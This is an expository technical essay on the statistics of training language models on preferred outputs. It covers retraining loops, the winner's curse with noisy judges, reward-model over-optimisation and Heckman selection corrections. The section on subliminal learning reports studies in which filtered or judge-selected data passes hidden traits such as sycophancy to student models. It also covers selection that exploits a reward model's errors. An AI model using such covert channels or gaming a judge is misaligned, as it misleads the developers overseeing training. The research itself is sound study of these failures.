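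Selection may have contributed. If the reward model didn't reward rhyme, rhyming was an ignored trait, and its frequency would stay level only on average. With 50 requests for poems and a rhyming rate of 30%, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 6 points in a round. Once a skill disappears from one version's samples, that version's winners can't restore it, but samples from an older version can. The remedy would have worked under either explanation, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

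### Many rounds of retraining

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze what happens when each new model trains on the outputs users preferred from the previous one, and this repeats indefinitely. Their example is an image service that shows users several pictures and later trains on the ones they pick. In each round, a user sees K outputs of the current model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. With K = 2, each round applies the same reweighting as training on the winners of pairs.

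The average of exp(r) provably rises in every round, by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs that it could already produce at the start. With very large K, t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a penalty strength β of 1/t, so a developer who keeps repeating SFT on winners gradually removes the penalty.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost nothing but aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer. This reward didn't favour any class directly, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares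 of the ten classes kept drifting apart. As with the word "AI", a trait spread because it accompanied the quality being rewarded.

Mixing in real data stopped the drift. With two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for pairs mixed in that proportion, the model stays within 0.69 nats of the real data, however many rounds follow.

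The update formula gives a similar result for a single trait. Suppose half the examples in every round are human-written and half of those have the trait. With w = 0.6, the trait's frequency in the training data levels off at about 55%, whereas without the human examples it would climb towards 100%.

Real data protects a model less if someone is deliberately picking bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data fails to defend against this.

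So far the judge's taste has stayed fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift towards the model's typical output after each round. If training uses only the selected outputs, any output with a large enough early lead can take over completely, and users end up preferring it. The final state then depends on where the process started. With enough reference data in every round, the process has a single stable outcome wherever it starts. They checked the theory on image models and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so the pattern is better established than how quickly it would develop in a modern chat model.

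### Traits that leave no visible sign

Filtering the winners may not remove unwanted traits, because a student can pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, or another animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student with SFT on 10,000 of the remaining replies and ask it about its favourite animal. For some animals, the student names the teacher's favourite far more often than before training.

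*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the original finding holds only when teacher and student share a base model. This condition is easy to meet in rejection sampling, where the generator is often an earlier version of the student. Later work traced the transfer of traits to a small number of "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly prevented the transfer.

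Nief and colleagues doubt that the channel is reliable. They found the effect with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

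The trait can also come from the judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary Qwen model wrote five number sequences per prompt, and a second copy, instructed to love an animal, judged them. The winner was the sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction. SFT on the winners raised the student's preference for the animal by 0.9 to 2.0 points over a control. The gap between students trained on the winners and students trained on the losers grew in a second round for all three animals, from 2.3 to 3.7 points for lions.

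These effects are small, and the judge was unusual. When it stated its choice in text, as most AI judges do, the results under DPO were weak and sometimes in the opposite direction. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that in reinforcement learning, a judge's preference for an animal passed to the student through scores alone in 17 of 46 testable settings, again with small effects. It detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

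Using an unrelated student is not a complete defence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scores existing preference pairs by how much a hidden instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, would increase a model's preference for the winner. Different student models trained with DPO on the 25,000 top-scoring pairs out of 740,000 acquired the trait. The pairs themselves were ordinary, so the trait came entirely from the selection.

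### Human authors have quirks too

Demonstrations written by people also reflect their writers' habits. *Llama 2* reports that examples from different annotation companies led to markedly different model performance. Annotators given the same instructions may share a trait as thoroughly as one model's outputs do, and nobody compares their answers with alternatives that lack it.

Still, demonstrations written by a large team have many authors. If one annotator in fifty opens every answer with a compliment, 2% of the demonstrations have one, while a single model with the same habit would put one in all of them. Annotators also don't retrain on their own best work before writing the next batch, so a judge's mild preference can't compound. Subliminal transfer, in its original form, requires the teacher and student to share a base model, so human authors can't cause it.

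These differences are shrinking as people use language models to help them write. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that this help changes the tone, vocabulary and even the meaning of people's writing, and makes it more alike. If fifty annotators all use the same assistant, the developer gets demonstrations from fifty people that all carry one model's habits.

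## The winner's curse

If a judge's scores contain random error, the output with the highest score tends to be one whose error raised its score, so it is usually worse than its score suggests. This is called the winner's curse. It occurs even when the errors cancel out over all the outputs, because choosing the highest score favours outputs whose errors raised their scores.

The winner's curse arises when an output wins partly because of a lucky scoring error. That error probably wouldn't recur, so a second, independent score for the winner tends to be lower than the first. Bias is a different problem, because a judge that adds a point for every bulleted list would add the same point if it scored the winner again. Low absolute quality is also a separate problem, since 16% of winners in the running example are bad even though the judge never makes a mistake.

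### From oil leases to decision analysis

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in 1971 to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to have overestimated the tract's value. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. More rivals make the problem worse. The engineers wrote that a bidder might feel fine about beating two or three others but should feel ill about beating 50.

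*On Competitive Bidding* later backed the claim with a formal model, and classroom experiments reproduced the effect. In one that Thaler describes, business students bid for jars worth $8 each. They guessed $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse. A winning bidder may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or may make a smaller profit than expected. Preferred outputs are subject to the milder version, since a preferred output can be better than the generator's average output and still be worse than its own score indicates.

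The winner's curse can also occur outside auctions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

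If the options really differ, the disappointment is smaller. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, it falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.21 when they are two units apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation.) The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. The size of the curse therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences.

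### How much of the advantage is real

Suppose an output's score s is its true quality q plus an error e. Among the generator's outputs for one prompt, q and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances V_q and V_e, and the error averages zero. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that reflects true quality:

h = V_q / (V_q + V_e).

The best straight-line prediction of quality from the score has a slope equal to the covariance of q and s divided by the variance of s. The error is unrelated to quality, so that covariance is just V_q, and the slope is h. For normal variables, the line also gives the exact average quality of outputs with a given score:

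E[q | s] = m + h (s − m),

where m is the generator's average quality. The judge picks the winner from the scores alone, so once we know the scores, learning which output won tells us nothing more about its quality. The formula therefore applies to winners too, and a winner's expected true advantage over the average output is its measured advantage times the reliability. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version of this result for candidates that share some of their error, and point out that the simple case is the breeder's equation from genetics.

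The measured advantage grows with the number of candidates. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. If the noise is as large as the spread of quality, reliability is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation 1.41 times that of quality. The winner of a pair then scores on average 0.56 × 1.41 ≈ 0.80 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality is on average only 0.40 above.

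| Candidates | Winner's measured advantage | Winner's true advantage | True advantage with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 |

The table is in standard deviations of quality, which a developer can't observe directly. If the developer rescales the scores to have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has a measured advantage of 1.77 and a true advantage of about 0.88.

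Noise in the scores distorts the estimate of the winner's advantage more than it reduces the advantage itself. If the scores have reliability h, the winner's true advantage is h times its scored advantage and √h times the advantage a perfect judge would have achieved. With a reliability of 0.5, the developer gets 71% of the possible improvement but, going by the scores, expects twice what they get.

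*Llama 2* measures the potential gain from rejection sampling as the gap between the highest and the median reward, which is a measured advantage of this kind. At a reliability of 0.5, half of that gap would not be real, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Using more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the overstatement, because its expected size is the same for each prompt. Absolute grades have the same problem. If a second labeller had regraded the samples that OpenAI kept for FeedME because they scored 7 out of 7, the average would almost certainly have been below 7.

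### How often judges agree

Developers can't measure reliability directly without knowing the true quality of each output, but agreement between judges gives a clue. When two normal quantities have correlation ρ, their signs match with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. The true gap between two outputs and the gap in their scores have correlation √h, so a judge picks the better output with probability

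½ + arcsin(√h)/π.

This accuracy is 75% when h = 0.5. Two equally reliable judges with independent errors have score gaps with correlation h, so they agree with probability ½ + arcsin(h)/π, which is 67% at the same h. Agreement is lower than accuracy because either judge can be wrong.

Most published agreement rates are in this region. The 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers is at the low end. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. AI judges agree about as often. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 of them agreed with one another on 74.0% of about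 50,000 pairs.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the mismatches may have been ties, since the scale included "about the same".

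Agreement rates can change a lot depending on how ties are counted. *MindTailor* (2026) cites human agreement of about 63% when ties count as a separate verdict and 81% when they are excluded. For three pairs of AI judges, it reports 66–76% with ties and 82–91% without.

| Judges | Agreement | Implied reliability | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.40 | 72% |
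| The same people three days later | 68% | 0.54 | 76% |
| Experts on research reports | 71% | 0.62 | 79% |
| OpenAI's labellers | 73% | 0.65 | 80% |
| 21 AI judges | 74% | 0.68 | 81% |
| People, without ties | 81% | 0.83 | 86% |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the formulas above, which assume that the judges have the same standard and make unrelated errors, and that the pairs are random draws from one generator. Judges who share a bias will agree more often than their reliability justifies, while different standards will make them agree less often, even if neither makes random errors.

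Cao and colleagues found evidence of such differences in priorities. When two AI judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of narrower questions, such as which response was more specific. Each judge weighted the qualities consistently across different samples of pairs, but the weights differed between judges. So part of the disagreement comes from consistent preferences, which would affect a judge's choices again, and part is noise.

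High reliability doesn't show that a judge measures the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so the difference arose because the panels were measuring different things, not because of noise.

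Suppose the judge in the running example picks the better answer only 75% of the time when the grades differ. Compared with a perfect judge, the share of good winners falls from 19% to 14.5%, and the share of bad winners rises from 16% to 28%. A developer who fine-tunes on these winners therefore gets 1.75 times as many bad demonstrations.

### Reliability within a prompt

Choosing a winner depends on how reliable the scores are among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47 over the whole dataset, which many developers would accept, but at 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help with choosing among answers to the same prompt.

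Using GPT-5's scores to choose among the four responses captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. The normal model predicts 27%, because in that model this share equals the correlation within prompts. Ties probably account for some of the shortfall, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and two-thirds of the pairs tied.

On 7,000 pairs of responses, choosing by GPT-5's separate scores for each response captured 21.1% of the possible gain, while asking GPT-5 directly which response was better captured 61.2%. The pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised the overall figures, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. Apparent noise in a judge can therefore come partly from a coarse scoring scale.

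### When the top score is still the best pick

If the judge scores every candidate with the same amount of normally distributed noise, the formula moves every score toward the average by the same proportion, so a higher score still means higher expected quality. The top-scoring output may not be the best, but no other candidate has a higher expected quality. The developer should keep it and lower the estimate of how good it is.

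This can change when some kinds of output are harder to score than others. In the study by Cao and colleagues, when AI judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. A short answer that a judge can check quickly may therefore get a much more reliable score than a long one full of obscure claims.

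Suppose a generator writes plain and elaborate answers of equal average quality, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for plain answers and 2 for elaborate ones, so the reliability of its scores is 0.8 for plain answers and 0.2 for elaborate ones. We should expect a plain answer that scores 1 point above average to be 0.8 points better than average, and an elaborate answer that scores 3 points above average to be 0.6 points better, so the plain answer is the better choice despite its lower score.

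Suppose the judge picks the top score from eight plain and eight elaborate answers, and the two groups are equally good on average. About 86% of the winners are elaborate, because the elaborate answers' scores vary more and so more of them land at the top. The winner scores 3.3 above average but has a true advantage of only 0.84. Including the elaborate answers lowers the true advantage, which would be 1.27 if the judge chose from the eight plain answers alone.

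This problem is smaller with pairs. If one candidate is plain and the other elaborate, each wins half the time, since the judge is as likely to underrate the elaborate answer as to overrate it. Elaborate answers, whose scores are noisier, gain an advantage only when an answer has to beat at least two others or score well above average. Ranking a pool of prompts together, as in one of the rules Lambert describes, would similarly favour prompts whose answers are hard to judge. In the comparisons of research reports, for instance, the experts agreed less about the arts and daily life than about law and technology.

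### Rare but very large errors

With normal noise, drawing more candidates always improves the winner on average, though by less than it would with a perfect judge. If the noise is heavy-tailed, with very large errors more common than in a normal distribution, drawing more candidates can make the winner worse.

For example, suppose a judge scores every output perfectly, except that it gives a random 1% of outputs the highest possible score. With two candidates, the judge almost never makes this error, and the winner is on average 0.55 standard deviations better than a typical output. That advantage rises to 1.53 with 25 candidates, then falls to 0.92 with 100 and 0.02 with 500. By then the batch nearly always contains at least one output with an undeserved top score, and that output wins. All the candidates are equally prone to error, but in a batch that large, an output with a slightly lower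 score would be a much better pick than the one with the top score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed this rise and fall in 2022 and described it as reward model over-optimisation. As developers select or train harder for a reward model's score, real quality first improves and then declines. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show that the problem persists in newer models. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and used a small reward model to pick the best. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

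Normally distributed noise with the same variance for every output can't produce such a fall, so the errors must have been heavy-tailed, systematic, or larger for some outputs than for others. Yu and colleagues argue that a reward model is accurate on typical outputs but not on unusual ones, and that a larger batch contains more unusual outputs with undeservedly high scores. Lowering the scores of unusual outputs removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which supports this explanation. Meta typically drew far fewer than 512 candidates per prompt for Llama 3, so ordinary rejection sampling may stop before the decline begins, though where it begins depends on the reward model.

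### An experiment on self-improving instructions

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in a system that rewrites its own instructions. A Qwen model follows a written instruction to do a task. In each of 20 generations, the model receives the current instruction and four of its own mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores these on a small selection set, which is the same in every generation, and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. This rule is called greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 other items.

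They planned the main study before running it, with eight runs for each combination of model, task and selection set size. TREC is a set of questions to classify by type, and Banking77 is a set of bank customers' messages to classify by intent. The table shows the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model and task | Overstated by, 16 items | Overstated by, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
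|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection items, the score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unused items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the runs with 16 items appeared to gain 12.5 points but actually got slightly worse. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on the other tasks.

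Most rewrites after the first generation were harmful, but none of the three stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, a rule that used results from a pilot study to discount the measured gains ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. A rule that chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear. The third rule, a significance test, did much worse on TREC. It ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one, because it accepted only three changes in 16 runs.

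Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance may already be stricter than it looks. Once an instruction has a lucky score, later candidates have to beat that score on the same items, and most can't. But their experiments don't isolate this mechanism.

An unbiased estimate of the gain was much easier to get. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the system had never used for selection. For runs with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the selection had used. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain in those runs, so 64 items are enough to detect a large overstatement but not to confirm a small improvement.

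These experiments select instructions rather than training examples. Their noise comes from having few test items, and each run selects a single instruction, whereas a file of winners results from thousands of separate choices. The 13 to 20 points therefore do not indicate how much a judge overrates the outputs in such a file.

The basic relationship carries over, and Hu and Tang tested it directly. They picked the best rewrite in each generation using one set of items and checked its advantage on another. With 16 items in the selection set, only 1% to 51% of the measured advantage was real, depending on the model and task. Their normal model's predictions of this share were off by 0.064 on average across all selection set sizes, and were too high when a few rewrites were far worse than the rest.

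Reusing a selection set also has a parallel in rejection sampling. When a developer runs several rounds with the same reward model, the errors that affected the selection of one student's training examples also affect the selection of the next student's, so they don't average out over the rounds.

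## Sample selection models from econometrics

An economist studying how education affects wages has much the same problem as a developer with a file of preferred outputs. Only people with jobs have wages, and who has a job isn't random. Econometricians model such data with two equations, one for the outcome and one for whether a case is observed. Applied to preference data, the same approach could estimate how good a generator's outputs are in general when only the preferred ones have grades.

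### Wages observed only for people who work

The standard model comes from Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977), a working paper that the journal *Econometrica* published in 1979. In its main example, a married woman takes a job if the wage she could earn exceeds the value she places on her time at home. The outcome equation is

wage = z·β + u,

where z lists characteristics such as schooling and experience, β gives their effects, and u stands for everything else that affects her wage. The selection equation is

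she works if m·γ + v > 0,

where m lists characteristics that affect whether she works, such as schooling and the number of small children, γ gives their effects, and v stands for everything else. The economist knows m for every woman but knows a wage only for those who work.

If u and v are unrelated, the missing wages only make the sample smaller. But suppose ambition raises both a woman's wage and her chance of working, and the survey doesn't measure it. Women with several small children then tend to work only if they are unusually ambitious, so the ones with jobs earn more than their characteristics predict. Heckman assumes that u and v are jointly normal and scales v to have a variance of 1. The average wage among women who work is then

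E[wage | works] = z·β + ρσ λ(m·γ), with λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t).

Here ρ is the correlation between u and v, and σ is the standard deviation of u. φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t, which is the probability of working. The inverse Mills ratio λ is 0.06 for a woman with a 98% chance of working, 0.80 at 50% and 2.37 at 2%.

The last term turns the missing wages into an omitted variable. A regression of wages on z alone leaves λ out and attributes its effect to whichever characteristics vary with it. Heckman's two-step estimator puts it back:

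1. Fit a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal curve, to all the women, and use it to calculate λ for each one.
2. Regress the wages of the women who work on z and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the others estimate β for all women, including those without jobs.

Heckman applied this to 1,735 married white women aged 30 to 44 from a 1967 survey. Small children and a well-paid husband made a woman less likely to work, and education made her more likely to. The correction mattered for the equation predicting hours of work, but he found little evidence of selection bias in hourly wages.

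### From workers to winners

An analyst who discards cases creates the same bias as people who select themselves, as Heckman points out, so the model also covers a developer who keeps only winners. The outcome is an output's absolute quality, which raters have graded only for winners. Winning replaces working. If z now lists the measurable features of an output and z′ those of its opponent, the equations become

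quality = z·β + u,

the output wins if (z − z′)·γ + (v − v′) > 0.

The features might include length or a reward-model score. The term v is the part of the judge's opinion that the features don't capture, and v′ is the corresponding term for the opponent. If the judge notices real quality that the features miss, u and v are correlated, and the winners are better than their features predict.

The two-step estimator can handle the fact that grades are always missing for rejected outputs. The developer still has the text of those outputs, so the probit can use both preferred and rejected outputs.

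If the developer has also deleted the text of the losing outputs, the first step fails because there are no losses to compare with the wins. Heckman calls a sample censored if the analyst can use it to estimate how likely a case was to be observed, and truncated if not, so deleting the losing outputs turns a censored sample into a truncated one. The analyst can make up for the deletion if the selection probability is known from another source. A developer knows that half of all paired outputs win, but the two-step estimator needs the probability for each kind of output.

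No selection model can recover outputs that the generator never wrote. The estimates describe the population the cases came from, which here is the generator's own outputs. Using z·β to predict a grade for the expert's answer in the running example would be pure extrapolation.

Nobody can observe the wage that a woman without a job would earn, but a developer who still has the losing outputs can pay someone to grade a random sample of them. The selection model is therefore useful mainly when grading is expensive or the winning outputs have already been graded.

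### What a win reveals

Suppose the quality of a generator's outputs is normally distributed, and measure it in standard deviations from the average. If the judge makes no mistakes, an output that beats an opponent of quality c must be better than c, so its expected quality is

E[q | q > c] = φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)) = λ(−c).

| Opponent's quality | Share of outputs that beat it | Expected quality of those outputs |
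|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 0.06 |
| −1 | 84% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.37 |

A dataset would label the winner "chosen" in every row. Yet a winner that beat an opponent one standard deviation below average has an expected quality only 0.29 standard deviations above average, while one that beat an opponent one standard deviation above average has an expected quality 1.53 standard deviations above average. A noisy judge makes both figures smaller. If the opponent's position is measured by its score, each figure is multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability.

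Evaluators encounter this effect when they rank models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares rankings made with different anchors. The correlation with human judgments differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. The title's advice to pick a mediocre anchor fits the table, because wins against an opponent that 98% of outputs can beat barely distinguish those outputs from one another.

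### A random opponent as an exclusion restriction

The two-step estimator works best with an exclusion restriction, meaning that some variable affects whether a case is selected but does not directly affect the outcome. Economists often call such a variable an instrument. In the wage example, the number of small children could be an instrument if it affects whether a woman works but not what an employer would pay her.

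Without such a variable, λ depends only on characteristics that are already in the outcome equation. The regression can then separate λ from them only because λ is nonlinear and their effects are linear. The curvature is slight, and for selection probabilities between 16% and 84%, λ stays within 0.11 of a straight line.

A randomly assigned opponent seems to be an unusually good instrument. It strongly affects whether an output wins, as the table shows, but it can't change the quality of a text the generator has already written.

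Suppose a generator's outputs have an average grade of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A coin flip decides which of two fixed opponents, with grades of 3 and 7, each output is compared with. The judge always picks the output with the higher grade, and raters grade only the winners.

| Opponent's grade | Share of outputs that win | λ | Average grade of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 0.29 | 5.58 |
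| 7 | 16% | 1.53 | 8.05 |

The average over all winners is 5.97, almost a point above the generator's true average. The first step calculates λ from the win rates. The second step fits a line through the two averages. The line has a slope of 2.0 and reaches 5.0 at λ = 0, the value of λ for an output that is certain to be selected. The estimator thus recovers both the average and the spread of the generator's outputs without grades for any losers.

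This works only if the opponent's quality is unrelated to the output's. In real data, the two outputs answer the same prompt, and a hard prompt tends to make both poor, so a weak opponent is a sign of a weak output. The developer would have to compare outputs to the same prompt or use something assigned at random, such as which of several models wrote the opponent.

### Judges who can see the opponent

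The restriction also requires that the opponent doesn't affect the grade. If the rater sees both outputs, a mediocre answer may look excellent next to a terrible one. Raters often grade outputs side by side. Annotators for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) were shown two responses and asked to rate each from 1 to 5. For the public dataset introduced in *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 graded four completions in one prompt.

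*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes AI judges as sensitive to anchoring, meaning they may rate the same response differently depending on what other examples they have seen. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured a related effect in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. They had a model answer a question, read short statements about it attributed to six people, and answer again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, with and without seeing the statements. Since the answer was identical both times, a systematic change in the rating had to come from the judge.

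The six judges reacted differently. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when the visible statements were all correct and lower when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no pattern. These results make it hard to assume that a losing answer has no effect on the winner's grade, or that the effect has the same direction for every judge. But the experiment doesn't measure the size of that effect, because the judges saw six short statements rather than a rival answer.

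Even a moderate effect would spoil the estimate. In the example with two opponents, suppose the judge grades the winner a point too high against the weak opponent and a point too low against the strong one. The winners' averages become 6.58 and 7.05, and the two steps give 6.5 for the generator's average instead of 5, which is hardly better than the uncorrected 6.65. If the judge errs in the other direction, the two steps give 3.5, which is much worse than the uncorrected 5.3.

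The obvious remedy is to grade each winner without showing the judge the loser. The judge prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does this by presenting one response at a time. But *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) finds that grades given in isolation bunch near the top of the scale and often tie, and that at least one in five differs from the judge's most frequent rating of the same response.

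Judges distinguish correct answers from wrong ones much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, the four open-weight judges gave known-correct answers an average of 3.91 and known-wrong answers 2.32 without a reference answer, and 4.90 and 1.60 with one. A fixed reference answer also preserves the exclusion restriction, because it doesn't change with the opponent, but few open-ended prompts have one.

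### Normality and weak instruments

Econometricians have long criticised Heckman's model for depending on the normal distribution, especially when the exclusion restriction is weak or absent. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) shows how much this can matter for neural networks. The networks predicted an outcome from a single input, but about half the outcomes were hidden. An unmeasured factor affected both the outcome and the chance of seeing it, with a correlation of 0.9. Howe checked how often the networks' 90% intervals contained the true outcome in regions where outcomes were usually hidden.

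| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of networks | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman's two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Both equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With an instrument, the two-step method's intervals came close to the intended 90% coverage, and the average error of its predictions was only 0.002. Without one, the average error was 0.778, larger than the noise's standard deviation of 0.5. The 84.7% coverage in the last row, from fitting both equations together, is misleading because the intervals contained the truth mainly by being so wide. That method's predictions were off by 0.582 on average, and it estimated the correlation at 0.14 instead of 0.9.

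Howe drew the errors from the normal distribution that the model assumes, so the figures with an instrument are close to a best case. The model did badly when Howe fitted it, without an instrument, to real data from public tables of benchmark results, where researchers choose which benchmarks to report. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation was exactly 1 or −1, a common sign that the data can't identify it.

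The normality assumption would also fit preference data poorly. Grades that bunch near the top of a scale aren't normally distributed, and neither are a judge's errors if a few of them are very large.

The opponent can also be a weak instrument if the measured features predict the judge's choices poorly, because they then give little information about how strong an opponent was. If the predicted chance of winning varies only between 45% and 55%, for example, λ varies only between 0.88 and 0.72, compared with 1.53 and 0.29 in the example above. An error of 0.1 in the average grade of one group of winners would then shift the estimate of the generator's average by about half a point, compared with at most 0.12 in the earlier example.

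Some preferred outputs have passed through more than one selection. In the second tranche of HH-RLHF, a preference model picked outputs by best-of-n before crowdworkers compared them. A single selection equation doesn't describe both steps. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) extends selection models to nested stages, where the analyst sees a stage's result only for cases that passed the previous stage.

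### Working back from the best of two

If the judge is perfect and one generator wrote both outputs, a developer can infer the quality of all the outputs from the winners' grades alone. If a share F of the generator's outputs is below some standard, the share of winners below it is F², as in the best-of-n formula, so the developer can recover F by taking the square root of the winners' share.

In the running example, 16% of winners are bad and 81% are bad or middling. The square roots of 0.16 and 0.81 are 0.40 and 0.90, so the generator must write 40% bad answers, 50% middling and 10% good, which matches the true shares. The method requires no data on losing answers, no features and no assumption of normality. For the best of n candidates, the developer takes the nth root.

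Susan Athey and Philip Haile applied the same reasoning to auctions in 2002. Statisticians call the highest, second-highest or lowest value in a sample an order statistic. If bidders' valuations are independent draws from one distribution and the number of bidders is known, the distribution of a single order statistic, such as the second-highest valuation, is enough to recover the distribution the valuations were drawn from.

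The square root is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. With a judge who picks the better grade only 75% of the time, 28% of the winners are bad, and the method would put the generator's share of bad outputs at 53% instead of 40%. If the developer knows the judge's accuracy j, the right equation for the share of bad winners is

F² + 2F(1 − F)(1 − j).

Setting this equal to 0.28 with j = 0.75 gives F = 0.40 again. But the developer then has to estimate j from other data.

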